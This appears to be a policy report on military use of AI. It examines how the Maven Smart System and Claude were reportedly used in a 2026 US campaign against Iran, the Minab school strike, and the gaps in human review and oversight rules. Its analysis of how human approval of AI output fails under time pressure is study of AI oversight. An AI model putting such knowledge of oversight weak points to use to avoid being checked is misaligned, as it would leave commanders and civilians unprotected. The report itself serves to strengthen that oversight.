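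The longer memo takes each reader an extra eight minutes but saves the writer 180, so the headquarters still gains time if no more than 22 people read it. Faster drafting is a clear benefit for a document that has few readers or stays the same length. The risk is with documents that go to everyone, such as daily summaries and standing procedures. In Weist's exercise in Kansas, for example, summaries became several times longer when a model wrote them.

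Longer documents can be useful. The infantry corporal's procedures covered points he had missed, which may one day help a soldier. But the person who decides a document's length usually no longer has to type it. Readers can have their own software summarise the memo, but then one model expands a few notes into six pages and another condenses them, and either can introduce errors.

Faster drafting may also increase the number of documents. Congress nearly tripled its new reporting requirements between 2000 and 2020, even though every report took people a long time to write. If officials believe that a report takes five hours, they will have less reason to refuse the next one. Inside a headquarters, a section that can produce a daily update in minutes may start producing one that nobody asked for. This is a prediction, since none of the published user figures include the number of pages or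 readers.

Office tools can reduce how much staff have to read and write. Central Command's staff read less because they used a model to find the passage they needed. Ukraine's decision to abolish two paper forms for drone units goes further, because once the data are in DELTA, nobody has to write or read those reports. If a chat tool makes such a form easy to fill in, staff are under much less pressure to ask whether anyone needs it.

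## Maven Smart System and the 2026 campaign against Iran

Maven Smart System is the software that American headquarters use to find targets, rank them and match them with weapons. Central Command used it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. People died in the campaign, including at a primary school in the town of Minab. The campaign is harder to study than a military exercise because most of the records are secret.

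### From drone footage to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts, and the software company Palantir has since turned it into a much broader system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises a talk about Maven by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It then suggests which unit is best placed to strike a target, from what direction and with which munition. Stanley said commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this, and can now go from identifying a target to acting on it in one.

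Maven spread quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020, and that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences. Combatant commands are the top American headquarters, each responsible for a region, as Central Command is, or for a function such as transport. A licence gives a staff access to the software but doesn't show how much they rely on it.

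Other countries have comparable systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's DELTA, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. All gather intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targets. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed the American, Ukrainian and Israeli cases. They found it hard to establish which technologies each system contained, and even harder to identify its role in a particular attack without privileged access. Both difficulties apply to the campaign against Iran.

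### The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

The smaller figure in this well-known claim comes from XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022, and the larger from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's research centre worked with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to analyse the corps's use of Maven.

The claim covers only the people who carry out the targeting cycle, which consists of choosing a target, assigning a weapon and judging the result. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes thousands of others who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war. A team of 20 can work quickly partly because these people have already done much of the work.

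An exercise also demands less of a staff than a war does. A wartime headquarters works day and night for weeks, so a team that needs 20 people at their desks needs at least 40 to cover two 12-hour shifts. If the 2,000 already included both shifts, that alone would cut the ratio from 100:1 to 50:1. The organisers of an exercise also know where the targets are and what they contain, so the staff don't have to find out whether someone else now uses a building.

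The two figures may also cover different kinds of targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider planning air strikes significantly more complex than the Army's targeting with artillery and missiles. If many of the 2,000 people in 2003 were planning air strikes, part of the reduction reflects an easier task. Nearly 20 years separate the figures, so faster networks and ordinary databases must account for another part.

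The saving may still be very large. Even if these differences made the claim ten times too generous, a staff would need only a tenth of the people. But a headquarters that uses the saving to cut staff also has less time to check each target. If it had to process 1,000 targets in 24 hours, 2,000 people split across two 12-hour shifts would provide 24 hours of labour per target, while 20 people would provide about 14 minutes. Central Command certainly had more than 20 people and had prepared many targets in advance, so these figures only illustrate how much review time a hundredfold reduction removes.

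The US military had already lost some of its targeting specialists. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says targeting became a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill such posts. A force short of targeting specialists has a strong reason to buy Maven, but fewer people who can notice when the software's suggestions are wrong.

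### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The American military struck targets in Iran at a very high rate from the first day.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| To 5 March | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| To 11 March | More than 5,500 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

The first two totals come from Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), the third from Central Command and the last from the White House. They are running totals of strikes and do not show whether each target still matched its description on the list.

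Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, credited AI with some of the speed. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports a video in which he said that various AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds and cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He did not name the tools or give an error rate.

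It is hard to tell how much of the tempo came from AI. Cooper described the opening as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, but the two campaigns differed in weapons, enemy and preparation. According to Albergotti, the military's AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets. The opening strikes fell largely on fixed sites, many of which would have been on lists Central Command had kept for years. Software could have ranked those sites and matched them with weapons even if it had found none of them.

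Striking more targets did not end the war. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target", yet by early April American forces had struck another 7,500 targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that Cooper told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The software may have done exactly what its users asked, but choosing which strikes would end the war was a different task.

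Even in a fast campaign, a headquarters could have had an officer spend half an hour checking each fixed target. At 340 targets a day, the checks would take 170 hours, or the work of about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, but staff could have spread that work over the weeks of planning before the war.

It is not publicly known whether officers made such checks. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approved the strikes, and that he was not seeking more (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon what role AI had in selecting targets and making legal judgements, according to Common Dreams' *Did US Military Rely on AI Targeting for Bombing of Iranian School?*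 (2026).

### Claude's role and the dispute with its supplier

Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven does. Albergotti writes that Anthropic's Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, while Maven as a whole suggests targets and helps to rank them. Klare describes a larger role for Claude, writing that it merged with Palantir's system in late 2024. He says commanders can use the combination to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them, read damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder attributes roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day to Claude within Maven.

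These accounts could all describe the same arrangement. If a commander asks for the most important radar sites and Claude retrieves and summarises the files on them, one observer may call that summarising and another suggesting targets. When something goes wrong, it matters whether the error arose in the summary, which would point to the model, or was already in the file, whichever model read it.

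When the war began, the Pentagon and Anthropic were already disputing the terms of use for Claude. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. DefenseScoop reported both the label and the military's continued use of Claude against Iran. Klare reported that by May the government had barred Anthropic from military work and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

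The courts have since disagreed about the label. A federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

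Whichever side is right, the dispute shows that a headquarters that depends on a supplier may lose a working tool during a war for reasons unrelated to the tool's performance. The supplier can set conditions the military won't accept, or the government can ban the supplier. A replacement model may perform just as well on average but leave out different information, so officers would have to learn what it tends to omit and testers would have to repeat their tests.

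The military depends even more on Palantir, which supplies the platform that holds the data and the planning screens. Replacing that platform would mean moving the data and retraining thousands of users, which is harder than swapping out the language model, a single component. The cheapest protection is probably to keep records in a format that another company's software can read and have a second model tested and ready.

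### The strike on the Minab school

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February, a school day and the first day of the war. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and, in 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school.

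There is strong evidence that the missile was American. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door that day. Shalev (2026) notes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war, and that in May Cooper acknowledged the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) had already reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* that, according to a US official, a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault.

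A United Nations fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion about responsibility in September. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission had reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its legal case convincing. That criticism applies to the war crime finding, which depends on what the attackers knew and did, and does not affect the evidence about the missile.

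The number of deaths is less certain.

| Origin of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| NPR, March 2026 | At least 165 | Not given |
| Iranian authorities, to The New York Times | At least 175 | Not given |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

Shalev reports the two lowest counts, and The New Arab reports the highest, 182 (168 children and 14 teachers). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) gives a figure of at least 175. The counts also differ on the number of teachers killed, with the prosecutor listing 26 and state media 14. In July, 25 American senators wrote that at least 175 people had died, including about 120 children, which seems to combine two of the counts. In the counts that separate children from adults, most of the dead were children.

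### How the school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. Cooper ordered a formal inquiry in March, and the investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. A US official later told CNN that the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, Egypt Independent reports. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the senators demanded the full report by 20 July. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had yet to release it. What is known about events inside the targeting system therefore comes mainly from anonymous officials.

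| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | A fence separates the school from the base | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school, in a tool with no link to the target database | Reported findings of the inquiry |
| Later years | Several reviews leave the database unchanged | Reported findings of the inquiry |
| December 2025 | A satellite image shows a walled-off school with people outside | Analysis by Amnesty International |
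| Before the strike | Officials ignore warnings that target data are old | Three anonymous sources |
| 28 February 2026 | A missile hits the school | Images, video and lists of the dead |

Several news organisations reported that the target data were out of date. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two people briefed on the preliminary findings, who said Central Command created the coordinates using old information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. This claim is well supported but still unofficial.

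"Outdated" may be too simple a description, however. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up and the same year the analyst noticed the change. The picture may have been recent enough to show a school, while the label in the database was older. In that case, new photographs would not have helped unless somebody also changed the label.

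The analyst's note could not reach the people who needed it. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The problem was well known. Target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and the Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

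There is less evidence for the claim that officials ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency". The senators treated this as an allegation. If it is true, someone had been told what to check and had the chance to stop the error shortly before the strike.

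The number of targets that carried the same warning still matters. Ignoring the warnings was reckless if 50 out of 1,000 targets had one, but if 900 did, the warnings gave officers little help in deciding which targets to check first, and rechecking them all would have taken much longer. Analysts reportedly could not update all the information before the war, which suggests the number was large. A better warning would have combined the age of the data with other signs of risk, such as a new fence or an entry in a public directory.

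Officers had other chances to catch the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. One former senior official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could use software to compare old and new images. An internet search might also have revealed the mistake, because Iranian business listings included the school.

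### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

Officials told The New York Times in March that they regarded the error as human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources agreed. They said that people had selected the base, a fixed target, in advance, and that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing images or finding the public listings.

Other accounts give AI more of the blame. Klare describes a preliminary assessment in which the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. However, he calls AI's role unclear and considers human error the most likely cause. O'Connor cites several reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

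Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as AI involvement. There is little evidence that software proposed the school as a new target, because the building was already in the database as a military site. Software may well have ranked that old entry, matched it with a missile and put it on the first day's list. This would fit both the claim that people chose the target and the claim that it came from an AI-generated list. The pace of planning with Maven may also have left officers less time or inclination to check the target, but only the records of who reviewed it, and for how long, could show that.

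A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that intelligence agencies build target databases on Maven. If Maven also issued the warnings, which is unconfirmed, then its users trusted its target list but ignored its warnings about that list. Automation bias would explain why they trusted the list, but not why they ignored the warnings. Officers may have accepted whichever outputs allowed the plan to proceed.

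### Faster processing of a wrong record

Software that ranks targets and assigns weapons uses the label in the record without checking it. It assigns a priority and a missile to a building marked "naval facility" in seconds, and each further step makes the entry look more official. Repeated human reviews can have the same effect, because if several officers left the Minab entry unchanged, it would look as if each had confirmed it.

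Combining many systems in one display can make this worse. When staff consulted eight or nine systems, they might notice that two disagreed and ask why. A single display saves them from checking each system, but it shows a conflict only if both sources feed into it and the software is designed to display disagreement. The tool that held the 2019 note was not connected to the target database, so a display drawn from that database would have shown no conflict.

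The number of wrong strikes is roughly N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of targets, e the share of records that are dangerously wrong and c the share of those that reviewers catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one record in 200 is dangerously wrong, the software adds no errors of its own and reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong records. A headquarters that strikes 100 targets a day would then make one wrong strike every ten days. At 340 targets a day, it would make one about every three days. If hurried reviewers caught only half of the wrong records at that pace, it would make nearly one a day.

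Striking a fixed target list faster does not by itself increase the total number of errors, but it gives the headquarters less time to learn from the first one. A source told CNN that officials knew within days how the Minab mistake had happened. At 340 targets a day, forces would strike another 1,700 during a five-day investigation, including some sites with equally old records. A slower campaign would have left more targets to recheck before they were struck.

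AI could also check target lists. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare the lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If a list had 10,000 entries, 50 of which had become civilian sites, and the software flagged 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, officers would get 45 real warnings and about 500 false ones. Examining each warning for half an hour would take about 270 hours in total, or 34 eight-hour shifts, which is a modest effort for a war planned over several weeks.

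Such a check would still miss five of the 50 sites, and its warnings would be useless if they went into another unconnected tool or officers ignored them. In Minab, a person had apparently found the right answer seven years earlier. The most valuable improvement may therefore be an ordinary rule that stops a planner from assigning a weapon to a target until somebody has resolved every open note about the target.

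Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He also said militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

### What a single case can show

The Minab strike shows that an error can pass through the whole American targeting process and kill more than 150 people. If the reports are right, it also shows where that process needs repair. But it doesn't establish how often such errors happen. Dividing one school by 13,000 targets could understate the rate, because people know about Minab only because so many children died there. A missile that hit an empty warehouse because of an equally old record might never attract attention.

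The case also doesn't show whether Maven made such mistakes more or less common. American forces mistakenly attacked the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, before Project Maven existed. A fair comparison would need the rate of mistaken strikes per target with and without the software, for similar kinds of targets.

The Pentagon could estimate the present error rate by choosing struck targets at random and having independent analysts establish what was there. The sample would have to be large, because even if analysts found no errors among 300 targets, there could still be up to about 130 wrong strikes among the 13,000. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because a military that doesn't check cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

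## Rules, review and the limits of human oversight

Most proposals for using AI safely in a headquarters depend on a person approving its output. The Minab strike suggests that approval offers little protection when nobody checks the underlying record. In other cases, the protection depends on what the rules require the approver to do and whether the approver has time to do it.

### The American directive on weapons

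The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon's screens must give operators clear feedback on its status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase still has no clear definition.

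None of this applies to a program that summarises reports, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover decision support systems, even those that recommend targets. They are probably right, but the result is odd, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator and rank the selected ones. A ranking program would therefore fall under the directive if a manufacturer built it into a missile battery, but apparently not if a staff ran it on a laptop and sent the battery the result.

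### Pentagon policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy's central principle is that "speed wins". Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

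The strategy does not require anyone to check a summary before approving it. A strategy memo would not normally include such detail, but this one also requires officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with it. An office that wanted to require slow, careful review would have to argue against the general direction of policy.

The department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the weapons directive, come closer to a rule for staff tools. They require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI. Hegseth's memo does not repeal them. But they do not define that care, so an officer who reads every source and one who skims the first paragraph could both claim to have followed them.

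On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which orders the Pentagon to rewrite the weapons directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a 90-day deadline and suggests the new version may relax the standard of human judgement for non-lethal or lower-risk uses. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods and, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), more training. The privacy group EPIC thinks the memorandum removes guardrails (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). These readings are compatible, since the Pentagon could expand training while loosening restrictions.

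Congress may add its own rules. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository for reports of failures and near misses. The House version requires less and leaves more to the Pentagon. A separate House bill, H.R. 9729, would put any use of force involving AI under a named human commander or operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include safeguards in the defence bill. All these proposals concentrate on the use of force, so they would largely not cover a supply summary.

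### NATO and international texts

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for AI that cover every military use and include clear human responsibility and traceability. Each member has to turn them into procedures. Australia, a NATO partner, has a similar gap between principle and procedure. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

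The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the international text that bears most directly on staff tools. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and calls for states to train users well enough to understand a system's limits and reduce automation bias. Neither the declaration nor UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 is legally binding. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI but sets no standard for reviewing its output.

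| Text | Does it cover staff tools? | What it requires of the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon weapons directive, 2023 | Only if the tool is part of a weapon system | Nothing for a summary |
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | Yes | Judgement, care and responsibility for the use of AI |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Yes | No duty to review |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | Clear human responsibility |
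| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Enough training to judge the output |
| UN resolution 79/239, 2024 | Yes, in general terms | Nothing specific, since it addresses states |
| Central Command's user statement for CENTGPT | Yes, for that tool | Personal responsibility for checking the output |

The most specific duty in the table is one Central Command wrote for its own chat tool, and even that does not specify how much to check. Stricter rules apply to target recommendations. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, however they found it. The Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, gives the commander final authority to approve targeting and the level of risk, as Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* notes.

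### How long a real check takes

A draft report might contain 60 factual claims, such as positions, times and fuel figures, each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good tool. The draft would have about a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of containing at least one error. If checking a claim against its source takes two minutes, the officer has the following choices.

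| Review | Time | Chance of finding a single error | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 percent |
| Ten claims at random | 20 minutes | One in six | 64 percent |
| Thirty claims at random | 1 hour | One in two | 45 percent |
| All 60, by an officer who recognises every error | 2 hours | Certain | 0 |
| All 60, by an officer who recognises four errors in five | 2 hours | 80 percent | 21 percent |
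| All 60, by two such officers working independently | 4 hours in total | 96 percent | 5 percent |

A random check of ten claims hardly improves the draft, and even the full check cannot reveal omissions.

Whether the full check is worth two hours depends on how long the report used to take. If the staff needed four hours to write it and the software needs ten minutes, they still finish nearly two hours sooner after checking everything. If they needed only 90 minutes, using the software and checking its draft takes 40 minutes longer. Long reports leave more time for checking. If the Pentagon's example of a 200-hour report drafted in five hours were accurate, the 195 hours saved would be enough to check 5,850 claims.

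Staffs can also divide the work. One officer would need ten hours to check an operations order with 300 claims, but five section chiefs could each check their own part in two hours. Alternatively, an officer can check only the ten claims that a decision depends on, such as whether a bridge is open. This takes 20 minutes and leaves errors elsewhere, but those errors are less likely to get somebody killed. If the officer knows which ten claims matter, this is a much better use of the time than checking a random sample.

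Better models will reduce the need for checking, though perhaps less than one would expect. If the software got 0.5 percent of claims wrong, about a quarter of such drafts would still contain an error. For nine in ten unreviewed drafts to be error-free, it could get only about one claim in 570 wrong.

### The reply that people also make mistakes

Officers who use these tools can fairly reply that human staffs make errors too, and that commanders only spot-check their work. If a tired staff gets 3 percent of its claims wrong, 84 percent of its 60-claim reports will contain at least one error. Software that gets 2 percent wrong would be an improvement even without review.

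Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a person can be responsible for a system without directly operating it. For example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, the pilot is to stay out of the loop but watch closely.

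The example works because a carrier launch is a narrow task governed by physics, and the Navy has repeated it many times. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, an April 2025 report from CSET, where Kahn works, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which nobody has accurate models. A fuel calculation is similar to the carrier launch, while a forecast of what the enemy will do depends on predicting people.

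A captain has also read the sources and can answer questions about them, while an officer who approves a machine-written draft often cannot. Spot checks mainly establish how reliable a captain is, and they can do the same for software. Checking ten random claims a day for 30 days covers 300 claims, which should include about six errors if the error rate is 2 percent and 15 if it is 5 percent. That is enough to notice a serious decline, even though the daily check does little to improve each report.

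Such a record applies only to one model doing one kind of work. If the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, a headquarters may have to start a new record just as the current one becomes useful.

### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, and that targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held the hearing, and its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), expressly included decision support systems. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon.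 Their warning was an expert judgement, and it is consistent with the arithmetic above, since an officer with five minutes for a two-hour check can review very little.

Kahn is more favourable to military AI than most of the witnesses, but agrees that a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security". Kahn trusts armed forces to manage this problem through testing, doctrine and training, because they control their users far more closely than a company controls its customers. That control is an advantage if they use it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress in a hierarchy, and do not adequately cover over-reliance or the gradual loss of skill.

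Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, apply the term automation bias only where a person had contrary evidence within reach. Weak bias means never looking at that evidence, and strong bias means seeing it and following the machine anyway. They consider an error a misuse of the system, rather than automation bias, if the officer had no reasonable chance to check. Training may help with both kinds of bias, but whoever sets the pace of the work has to give approvers enough time to check.

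### Named validators and links to sources

Making one person answerable for each draft should discourage staff from assuming that somebody else has checked it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose this for attacks that use AI recommendations, and a headquarters could do the same for reports. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a research review that found automation bias depends partly on how an organisation distributes accountability. This support is indirect, since no public trial seems to have compared staffs with and without named validators.

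Accountability can also discourage officers from overruling the software. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in a Modern War Institute article that an officer who overrules it and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows it can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. A named validator also needs enough time. At two hours a draft, one officer can check four in an eight-hour shift, so an officer given 20 is held accountable for drafts they had no time to check.

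Links to sources are one way to save those hours. If a link to the exact passage cut each check from two minutes to 30 seconds, the officer could check all 60 claims in half an hour. But about a third of SmartBook's citations were irrelevant, and its users opened the sources less often as they grew used to the system.

### Limits on use

CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and for what purpose a staff may use a tool, and adjust the limits as risks change. Its criteria come down to three questions:

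- Is the tool's scope well defined, and does the present task fall within it?
- Do the data support the tool's conclusions, given that data on real combat are scarce and opponents try to deceive?
- What can this staff and this tool do together, including under stress?

A tool that summarises logistics reports well might meet all three criteria for that job but fail the first if someone asks it to predict where the enemy will attack. General chat tools are the hardest to limit in this way, because they will respond to almost any request. CSET reports no test of whether its criteria prevent errors.

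Some evidence favours limiting what the software produces. The review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system recommended a specific action than when it only supported the analysis. This is a reason to leave the plan itself to people, as the Fort Polk brigade did.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes much further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. One condition for ending the moratorium is that the speed and scale of such systems stay within people's cognitive capacities. Armed forces are unlikely to accept the moratorium, but the condition is sensible for any staff document. A headquarters could work out how many drafts its officers can properly check in a day and produce no more than that.

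### Training and certification

CSET also wants operators to train on a system's limitations, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations and regular recertification of units. The evidence that such training helps is mixed. The West Point study could not show that training explained the cadets' better results, and warning the Australian trainees about wrong labels may have led them to ignore correct ones too.

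Experienced people can also rely too much on automation. In a 1998 study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. Radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when software gave them wrong advice about mammograms, though the less experienced seemed to follow it more.

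An examination would be more convincing if it measured how many planted errors a candidate caught under a normal deadline. Certification would also have to keep up with the software, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models leaves little time for that.

### Incident logs

An incident log records what went wrong, which tool was involved and who noticed. CSET proposes that a responsible AI officer in each unit keep one, much as units already report accidents, and the Senate bill would collect such reports centrally. These records seem clearly needed, because an organisation cannot learn much about a tool's mistakes if it cannot tell when it used the tool. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control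 It*.

A log contains only the errors that somebody noticed and was willing to report. A unit with 20 entries may have worse software than a unit with two, or it may just have more careful officers. To interpret the entries, a headquarters needs the number of drafts it produced and the results of some random checks. It should also keep the original draft beside the corrected one, which takes almost no effort and shows what the reviewer changed. CSET gives reasons for keeping logs but no measurements of their effect. A log also cannot protect the first person harmed by an error.

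### Practice without the software

Hay compares working without AI to navigating by map and compass when GPS fails. Practising this is meant to let the staff keep working when the connection drops and to preserve the skills officers need to recognise a bad draft. The first benefit is hard to dispute, but support for the second comes mostly from civilian research, including what Hay calls preliminary studies in which heavy users of AI put less mental effort into solving problems.

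Hay acknowledges that the Army does not know how automation bias affects its units under combat stress, and wants it to run experiments at its training centres, including one comparing sleep-deprived and well-rested units. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills, which might supply some of the missing evidence. Until then, staffs have to guess how often to practise. One exercise a year would probably keep officers familiar with the paper forms but do little to maintain their ability to notice when a fuel figure looks wrong.

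### Interfaces that make the user pause

How software presents its advice can strongly affect whether people follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulator experiment in which pilots faced an engine fire and an automated checklist told them to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters complied, although their instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Hay adds that in NASA's experiments with electronic checklists, crews also talked to each other less before acting, so they lost a chance to catch the error.

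Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to slow users down before they accept a recommendation. The reflection machine is a program that questions users about their decision, and the defeater is a piece of information that counts against the recommendation. In a headquarters, the software might ask an officer which report shows that a bridge is open before accepting the officer's approval, or display the one patrol report that contradicts that report. Jovchevski and colleagues expect both tools to reduce automation bias, but their argument is mainly philosophical, and they report no trial with a command staff.

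The warnings that officials reportedly ignored before the Minab strike suggest how adding friction to review can fail. People learn to click through a question that appears on every draft. Answering a question about each of 60 claims, at 15 seconds each, would also add 15 minutes. A headquarters could ask only about claims that are old, rest on a single source or conflict with another report, if the software can identify them. It could also plant an occasional known error and tell the officer afterwards whether they caught it. This would keep reviewers alert and measure how well they review, but somebody would have to remove the planted errors before the report goes out.
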